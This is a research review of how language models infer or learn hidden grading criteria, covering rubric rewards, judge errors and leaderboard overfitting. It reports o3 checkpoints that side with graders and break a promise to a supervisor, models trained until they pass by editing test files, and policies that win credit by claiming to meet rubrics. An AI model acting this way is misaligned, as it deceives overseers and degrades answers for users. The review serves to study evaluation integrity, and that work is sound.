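Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little over the run, so a greater ability to absorb documents about anyone's preferences doesn't fully explain the shift toward the grader.

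Quotation marks don't matter much, so the team also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing a programming task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. Each copy made the choice about 300 times.

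| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed that rate, but learning that it rewards honesty changed it greatly. The model may have already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, a sensible guess about most programming tests. But documents that discuss honesty at length may also make a model more honest in general. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises in both conditions than it had before.

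The experiments show how strongly a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes about the criteria. They don't show that models guess hidden criteria accurately, since the researchers deliberately gave the models false beliefs. Hiding a rubric becomes pointless only if a model both guesses the criteria accurately and acts on its guess.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the dependence. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained versions of two open models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

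It is less clear that ordinary reinforcement learning has this effect on most models. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor set-up.

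### Why varied training may encourage guessing

Reasoning about graders can become more common during training even if it is never rewarded directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this kind of effect with a toy model of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on an action's quality. Actions can also have a trait that correlates with quality but doesn't affect the reward. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It could not spread if no action had it at the start. Thinking about the grader could spread in the same way if a model sometimes does it and tends to score higher when it does.

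How far reward-seeking spreads may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking with behaviour that earns high reward without aiming for it. In this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity it needs, and the boundary between where it wins out and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

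The intuition is that spreading the same amount of practice over more kinds of task leaves less for each, so a trick that works on only one kind gets little reinforcement, whereas working out what the grader wants can help on all of them. A toy model can't show that this happens in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this framework might make it possible to check whether it does.

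If more varied training does encourage reward-seeking, evaluators who vary the tasks and criteria to stop a model from learning any one checklist might teach it to guess checklists instead. The o3 results don't test this, since they compare stages of one run, not runs with more and less variety. Varied training should also strengthen the many useful skills that carry over between tasks, such as arithmetic.

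### Job candidates who guess what assessors want

Psychologists have studied the same kind of guessing in job candidates for decades. Many employers use assessment centres, where assessors watch candidates in exercises such as group discussions and rate them on dimensions such as leadership or cooperation. Employers often don't tell candidates what the dimensions are. Kleinmann (1993), in *Are Rating Dimensions in Assessment Centers Transparent for Participants?*, found that candidates who recognised more of the dimensions tended to get better ratings. Researchers later called this skill the ability to identify criteria.

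To measure how well candidates can guess the criteria, researchers ask them after an exercise to write down what they think the assessors were looking for. Raters then score how well these guesses match the actual dimensions. This is much like having a model write its own rubric and counting how many of its criteria match the real ones. The method avoids the hindsight problem in PaperGym's measure because candidates don't see the real list before they guess.

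Skill at guessing hidden criteria seems fairly general. In *Candidates' Ability to Identify Criteria in Nontransparent Selection Procedures* (2007), König, Melchers and colleagues put 95 candidates through an assessment centre and a structured interview. Candidates who guessed the criteria well in one tended to guess well in the other. Guessing scores in one procedure also predicted performance in the other, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

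That could mean hidden criteria reward people for reading assessors. Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, take a more favourable view. Employees rarely get a complete list of what their job requires either, so someone who can work out what a situation demands should do better both in the interview and at work. On this view, selection procedures predict job performance partly because candidates guess the criteria.

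Telling candidates which dimensions they will be rated on should remove some useful information from the ratings, because everyone can aim at the right things. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2016) found evidence of this in *Transparency of Assessment Centers*, where ratings predicted job performance better when candidates did not know the dimensions.

I find this defence of guessing only partly convincing. Studies of selection commonly measure job performance by asking supervisors to rate it. An employee who is good at reading what evaluators want may use that skill to impress both assessors and supervisors without doing better work, which would produce the same correlation.

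It is defensible for a language model to guess at hidden criteria when it is guessing what the user needs. People who ask about a headache don't list the warning signs they want to hear about, and a model that works these out is more useful to them. Guessing what the grader credits leads to the same answer as long as the rubric is good. The two guesses lead to different answers when the rubric has a flaw, such as giving credit for a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

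An evaluator could test whether a model is thinking about the user or about the grader by asking questions where the user's needs and the likely rubric call for different answers. Suppose a user with a headache mentions that they saw a doctor this morning, who found nothing serious and told them when to come back. This user has little need for an explanation of when to see a doctor, but a model that is thinking about how graders score medical answers will probably include one anyway.

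## How training rewards teach criteria the model never reads

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a rubric's criteria without showing it the rubric, as long as a judge applies the rubric and returns a score. The versions of o3 that reasoned about their graders had some notion of a grader, but a model can learn criteria this way without one. If training has already shaped its answers to fit similar rubrics, the model doesn't need to guess the one it is graded on.

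### One update on the headache rubric

Most experiments with rubric rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same question and compares the scores. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about paracetamol. All four list the warning signs (weight 1), none states the dose limit (weight 2), and only answers A and B say when to see a doctor (weight 2). The judge, which has the rubric, gives A and B a reward of 3/5 = 0.6 and gives C and D 1/5 = 0.2.

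GRPO turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

The algorithm then makes every word of A and B slightly more likely in future, and every word of C and D slightly less likely. One group isn't enough to show that the sentence about the doctor raised the scores, so a friendly greeting in A gets the same increase. Over thousands of questions, greetings appear about equally often in good and bad answers, so the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The sentence about the doctor keeps appearing in the higher-scoring answers, so it becomes more common. This happens even though the rubric was never in the policy's input and the judge returned only one number per answer.

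A criterion has this effect only while the answers differ on it. All four answers lose the same two points for omitting the dose limit, and this shared loss disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The policy has to state the limit at least occasionally before training can reinforce doing so.

Training probably reinforces a stock sentence more readily than tailored advice, because the same sentence can earn points on every question whose rubric has a similar criterion. Results from one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs fit this. The policy's success on criteria that ask for a safety disclaimer, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while its success on criteria that require a specific factual statement rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

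### What a rising reward can mean

When a model's reward rises during training, the model may have learned the construct that the criteria are meant to measure, the criteria themselves, or the judge's errors. If it has learned the construct, it will tell someone who took three times the paracetamol limit to go to hospital. If it has learned the criteria, it will say when to see a doctor whether or not the advice fits. If it has learned the judge's errors, it might write "keep to the recommended dose", which the judge wrongly credits as stating the dose limit.

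The reward looks the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires two more evaluations of the answers, one by a more accurate judge using the same rubric and one by someone who isn't using the rubric.

| What the policy has learned | Score from the training judge | Score from better judges with the same rubric | Quality judged without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The construct | Rises | Rises | Rises |
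| The criteria | Rises | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| The judge's errors | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Stays flat or falls |

Real training usually produces a mixture, so all three scores may rise by different amounts.

### Learning the judge's errors

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the judge's errors from real gains on the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The model went through each set five times and wrote 16 answers per question each time. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive to run.

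The better judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel re-graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each field at regular checkpoints, and its verdicts never affected training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

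The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only the credit that the policy has newly gained. For criterion $k$ of question $i$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge gives credit at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and let $w_{ik}$ be its weight. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik} J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik}}.$$

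A rate of 39% means the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited weight. Requiring unanimity makes this a cautious estimate.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may reflect shrinking real gains, since the rate is a share of new credit. But the policy's score on HealthBench, which a different model graded, also declined, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then falling to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450. Each set-up had only one training run, although two larger Qwen models trained with the weaker judge showed a similar rise in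 exploitation of about 25 points.

GPT-4o-mini seems only modestly worse than the panel members at judging ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with medical experts on a separate set of answers. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 score of 76.3 out of 100, and the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9. A modest difference on ordinary answers can matter a lot in training, because the policy moves towards the answers the judge overrates.

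The errors were fairly ordinary. Of the 53,447 credits given wrongly, 36.0% went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

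Wrongly crediting an answer on one criterion can change the sign of its advantage. Suppose answer C says "keep to the recommended dose" and the judge counts this as stating the limit. C's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the group's mean becomes 0.5, and C's advantage changes from −1 to about +0.58. Training now reinforces C, even though it gives neither the limit nor any advice about a doctor. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes such sign changes and calls the underlying error "vacuous credit".

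Fan and Yoon also tested how much the judges' verdicts depended on the content a criterion required. They had GPT-5.5 delete that content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have.

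In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case. They gave a larger model the rubric and told it to write science answers that would maximise the score. They trained a smaller model to imitate those answers without seeing the rubric, then trained it further with rubric rewards. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the smaller model's answers for remarks about rubrics or about the answer's own correctness and form. The judge gave full marks to one physics answer, which included statements that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria.

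The team then re-graded the flagged answers with the same judge, telling it to give no credit for such claims alone. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The imitation stage may have introduced the habit, which the rewards then strengthened. Either way, the policy had learned that the judge rewarded announcements of success, regardless of the physics.

### Comparing a policy with and without the rubric

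Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the current policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), the gap is

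$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right).$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's behaviour without the rubric becomes more like its behaviour with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, around the time the panel's score peaked. The training reward did not indicate the peak, so a developer without a panel could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

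The narrowing gap is also fairly direct evidence of criterion leakage in the broad sense, because the policy increasingly writes as if it had the rubric. It doesn't show that the policy could list the criteria, or that it learned the ones for these particular questions. Answers written to a rubric probably share features, such as disclaimers and thorough lists, that satisfy almost any medical rubric. Learning more medicine would also narrow the gap. Repeating the calculation with a rubric from a different question would show how much of the narrowing is specific to the correct rubric.

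The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric. In both runs with the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges who weren't using the rubric preferred the untrained models' answers.

The same experiment suggests that most of the information in a hidden rubric stays hidden. In the medical run with the weaker judge, the panel's score for answers written without the rubric rose from 0.25 to 0.38 at its peak. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, so training closed only about a quarter of the gap. In science it closed about a sixth. Part of the remaining gap comes from plain facts, because nearly half the weight in these rubrics is on specific statements that a model can copy once it reads them.

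### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

Using the stronger judge didn't ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final policy from the medical run with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

In the terms of the table above, the trained policy learned the criteria at the expense of the construct. On seven-point scales, it gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness, and its answers nearly tripled in length.

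The size of the reversal may depend partly on the prompt, which told the rubric-free judges to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it makes a long-winded policy likely to lose. Physicians did not make this comparison. On HealthBench questions, overall quality declined much less, by 0.24 points compared with 1.02.

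Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out. A rubric can list facts that an answer should contain, but not easily every way the answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong, so padding an answer does little to lower its score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easy, minor criteria. After ordinary rubric training, the small model Qwen3-4B answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

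The researchers scored the model on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which they call coverage, and on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer suits the user, which they call appropriateness. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then changed how they computed the reward from the criteria.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
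|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, with answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same wording, with criteria grouped so that all in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same wording, with one overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

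If the headache rubric grouped the dose limit with the advice about a doctor, an answer would earn those four points only by including both. Answers A and B would then score 0.2, the same as C and D, and the stock sentence would earn nothing by itself. But GRPO can't learn from four equal rewards. When the researchers merged each whole rubric into one all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards.

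The grouped version is good evidence that addition causes some of the loss. It recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost without any new criteria, so missing criteria can't explain that part. But about two thirds of the loss remains, and even ProRubric leaves the model well below where it started. In science, regrouping the original wording recovers at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

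Some of the study's own results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Before training, the researchers edited answers and checked how the reward changed. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward under the weighted sum, because no criterion forbade it. It lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric, whose voiding conditions cover such mistakes. Removing those conditions from ProRubric lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, though that is within the variation between training runs.

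Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and they describe different flaws in the same reward. Regrouping stops easy criteria from making up for a missed one, but it can't penalise a fault that no written criterion covers. It is unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from such omissions, because ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups and longer answers still get higher scores.

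Appropriateness isn't a perfect measure of the construct either. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, and the untrained model scored well on them partly by giving cautious answers that left a lot out. Two judge models from different companies also compared answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum. In science they disagreed almost completely, and in creative writing both preferred the trained model. The harm from learning criteria evidently depends on the subject, and perhaps on whether extra material is a fault in that subject.

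### Learning from a copy that has the rubric

Developers can also teach criteria without having a judge score anything. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses only the method that PaperGym used as a first step, in which one copy of the model sees the rubric and teaches another copy that doesn't. The teacher stays fixed and corrects the student's own answer token by token.

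If the student has just listed warning signs, for example, the teacher might assign a much higher probability to a sentence about the dose limit than the student does. Training then makes the student more likely to write one. This method gives a correction at every token, whereas GRPO gives each answer one number, and it can teach the student to mention something that none of its own answers contained.

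Across four Qwen models, putting the rubric in the prompt raised rubric scores by 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science. After training, the student models gained an average of 8.8 points on new medical questions and 3.5 on new science questions with no rubric in the prompt. These gains are about 20% and 11% of the increase from seeing the rubric, close to what GRPO achieved in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

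A student trained without a judge can't learn the judge's errors, and the results partly support this. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the medical claims in answers from one of their models. Training with GRPO and GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised the share of false claims from 30.5% to 45.1%, while self-distillation raised it to 35.1%. The smaller increase suggests that a weak judge causes much of the harm, but false claims still became more common without one. A teacher trying to satisfy a rubric can encourage padding too.

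*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method by giving some teachers the rubric for a different question. The untrained model averaged 65.9 across six benchmarks, mostly in science. Students averaged 70.6 when the teacher had a rubric generated for the right question, 70.0 when the rubric came from another question, and 69.9 when one generic rubric was used for every question.

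So nearly all the gain came without the right criteria. Having any rubric may prompt the teacher to write more careful and complete answers, which would partly be a real improvement in what the evaluation is meant to measure. Or rubrics may have so much in common that the wrong one still teaches useful criteria. Gu and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the teacher made up for a bad rubric by using a reference answer. Whichever it is, a higher score after rubric training doesn't prove that a model has absorbed particular hidden criteria.

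### Rubrics that share a template

If training mostly teaches what rubrics have in common, hiding the test rubric protects little when the training rubrics come from the same source. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench. They kept these conversations and their rubrics out of training. But they had a language model write rubrics for about 2,000 other medical dialogues, using the rubrics of similar cases from the rest of HealthBench as examples.

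The trained model's score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 7.0 to 27.5, and to 37.3 with 28,000 dialogues. It had never seen the test questions or rubrics, but its training criteria imitated others from the same benchmark. HealthBench also reuses some criteria outright. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that it applies 34 criteria that physicians agreed on across thousands of conversations. A method such as Rubric Dropout, which leaves out random criteria during training, may weaken what the model learns from any one criterion, but the model can still learn the same thing from similar criteria in other rubrics.

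Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that their model didn't just learn reusable patterns. They compared the wording of training rubrics for different cases and found near-duplicates in only 0.08% of pairs, versus 1.29% when a model wrote rubrics without the HealthBench examples. This shows that the training rubrics rarely repeat one another word for word, but not that they differ in substance from the test rubrics. "Advises seeing a doctor if the pain persists" and "recommends medical review when symptoms don't improve" share almost no words, but the same stock sentence satisfies both.

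Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. In a smaller experiment, training with rubrics based on HealthBench examples raised the score from 7.2 to 17.9, while training with rubrics written without those examples raised it only to 10.7. The team credits the difference to better rubrics, which fit each case more closely. But rubrics based on HealthBench examples should also prepare a model better for HealthBench, even if they don't teach it better medicine.

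The gains were uneven. With 2,000 dialogues, the score for completeness rose from 0.8 to 38.1 and the score for accuracy from 24.1 to 31.8, while communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3. This resembles the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues saw, although the rise in accuracy suggests that the model also learned some medicine. A physician judged 90.7% of a sample of the generated criteria to be clinically meaningful, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of the trained model's advice.

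## How returned scores reveal a hidden test

A developer who can't see a test can still learn about it by submitting answers, looking at the score, changing something and trying again. Each score reveals some information about the hidden answers, even if the model never trains on the test, so an evaluator who returns enough scores can reveal the test itself.

### What one score gives away

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the evaluator returns only the number of correct answers. A developer can answer "yes" to everything and then change one answer at a time. If the score rises, the right answer to that question is "no", and if it falls, the right answer is "yes". After the first submission and 99 changes, the developer can work out the last answer from the total, so 100 submissions recover the whole key.

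The method is wasteful because each change settles only one question, while the score has 101 possible values. A count of correct answers on $n$ items carries at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, where one bit settles one yes/no question. For 100 items that is about 6.66 bits. The key contains 100 bits, and

$$\frac{100}{\log_2 101} \approx 15.02,$$

so a developer needs at least 16 scores to be certain of recovering it.

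A good strategy comes fairly close to this limit. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (Martinsson, 2022) reviews an equivalent puzzle, in which a player weighs groups of coins to find the counterfeits. About $2n/\log_2 n$ weighings are enough for $n$ coins when $n$ is large. For 100 items, the formula gives about 30.

A weighted score can reveal more than a plain count of criteria met, at least to someone who knows the weights. In the headache example, where the weights are 1, 2 and 2, a score of 0.2 must mean that the answer met only the criterion about warning signs. If the weights were 1, 2 and 4, every score would identify which criteria the answer had met.

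A rubric in ordinary language is harder to reconstruct than a yes/no key because the developer has no list of possible criteria to choose from. But the developer can raise scores without knowing the rubric's wording. If adding a sentence about seeing a doctor raises the score by 0.4, the developer has enough reason to add one to every answer.

### Keeping the best of several scores

Returned scores can also mislead when nobody is trying to learn the answers. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that are all equally good, each with a 50% chance of answering any item correctly. The developer tests all of them on the same 1,000 items and reports the highest score. Luck alone spreads the scores around 50%, with a standard deviation of

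$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.58 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The developer can therefore expect to report about 50 + 2.0 × 1.58 = 53.2%, although no version is better than 50%. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 2.4 points for 10 versions to 5.1 points for 1,000.

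Real versions of a model tend to get the same items wrong, which makes the gain smaller. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their mistakes, which would reduce the 3.2-point gain to about 2 points.

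Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this kind of inflation in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, with eight model designs per benchmark and 30 random combinations of training settings per design. For each design, they took the combination that did best on the test set and the one that did best on separate data, and compared their test accuracy. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, averaged over 30 repetitions.

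Unequal access to the test scores distorted the rankings more than reuse of the test set itself. When every design had its settings chosen on the test set, the rankings barely changed, with one pair of neighbours swapping places on each of two benchmarks. When only one design had this advantage, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

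Chatbot Arena gave some companies this kind of advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that it let a few of them test many unreleased models anonymously and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private models from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from university labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

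To see how much luck contributes, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company allowed to choose would publish the higher score. By the same reasoning as for the 27 versions above, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and part of that gap may exist because voters really preferred the second version.

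Companies also received the questions users asked their models. Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by raising its share of a model's training mix from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. This narrow gain suggests that the model had mostly learned what Arena's users ask and like.

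LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed parts of the study. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score, objecting that the numbers behind the claim had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. Those numbers did come from a simulation, and the study reports the result inconsistently. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

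LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the paper's 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the paper's leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but which are not fully open-source. The paper's estimates for these models and fully open-source ones add up to 38.6% of the data.

The operator defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version that users prefer, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is a good reason to test several versions, but not to publish the score used to choose the winner. New votes on the chosen version would remove the part of its lead that came from luck.

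Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the scores of all submitted models, including private ones, and to limit how many a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena said it was working with them to amend the paper's claims. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. LMArena, now called Arena, still has its reply on its website.

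### Combining what earlier scores reveal

Picking the highest score ignores everything the other scores reveal. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that uses them, on a test with yes/no answers:

1. Submit $k$ sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random sets, the vote would score about 57% by a rough calculation, compared with about 52% for the best single set. On new items, the attacker would still score 50%.

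With $n$ items and $k$ submissions, this attack can inflate a score by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. If the developer had to fix all the submissions in advance, the largest error would grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. The difference comes from adaptivity, which means basing a submission on earlier scores.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how an evaluator can keep answering questions about a hidden dataset without revealing it. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data, which the developer already has, with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the algorithm only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with $n$, the number of examples in the hidden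 dataset, as long as the number of times the scores differ grows no faster than $n^2$.

The same paper explains why brief feedback is safer. A developer who receives $b$ bits in total could have received at most $2^b$ different messages, and so could have ended up with at most $2^b$ different models. Suppose each model has a probability of at most $\beta$ of scoring much better on the hidden data than its true performance warrants. The probability that any of them does so is then at most $2^b\beta$, which stays small if $b$ is small.

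Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies this idea to a leaderboard. The evaluator chooses a step size $\eta$ and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the participant's previous best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and a participant's best error rate is 0.30. If a new submission has an error rate of 0.294, the participant gets back 0.30 and learns only that it was not a clear improvement. If it has an error rate of 0.286, the participant gets back 0.29. An error rate can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so the total feedback is limited however often the participant submits.

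Blum and Hardt proved how far a published best score can be from the true one in the worst case. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Leaderboard | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Returns nearly exact scores | At least $\sqrt{k/n}$ |
| Ladder, with a well-chosen step | At most $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ |
| Any possible leaderboard | At least $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ |

With 4,000 items, increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 but raises the second by only about 11%. The protection does little harm to honest participants. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own.

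A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder, because each account gets its own feedback. A company that enters 27 private models as separate participants effectively has 27 accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

More importantly for rubrics, the Ladder and Thresholdout protect only against fitting the particular items in the hidden set. If a stock sentence about seeing a doctor earns points on most medical questions, it would also raise scores on fresh questions with similar rubrics, so the Ladder would correctly report an improvement.

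### Why reuse did little damage on Kaggle and ImageNet

Researchers once thought that reusing test sets was already inflating scores in practice. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence. Kaggle bases its final ranking on test items that gave entrants no feedback, so the gap between a submission's public and final scores estimates the inflation.

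Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured this gap in 120 competitions and found little inflation. Even among the best submissions, it was typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy, although one competition had received about 35,000 submissions. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the five with the largest gaps had test sets that were very small or whose two parts differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

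In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, which at first suggests that the original scores were severely inflated.

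But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the better models, which were mostly newer, tended to lose less. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more, because their developers could learn from more earlier results. Each point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

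Several explanations for why reuse did so little harm may all be partly right. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. Even by a standard calculation that ignores similarity, about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images with every score probably within 1 point of its true value. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

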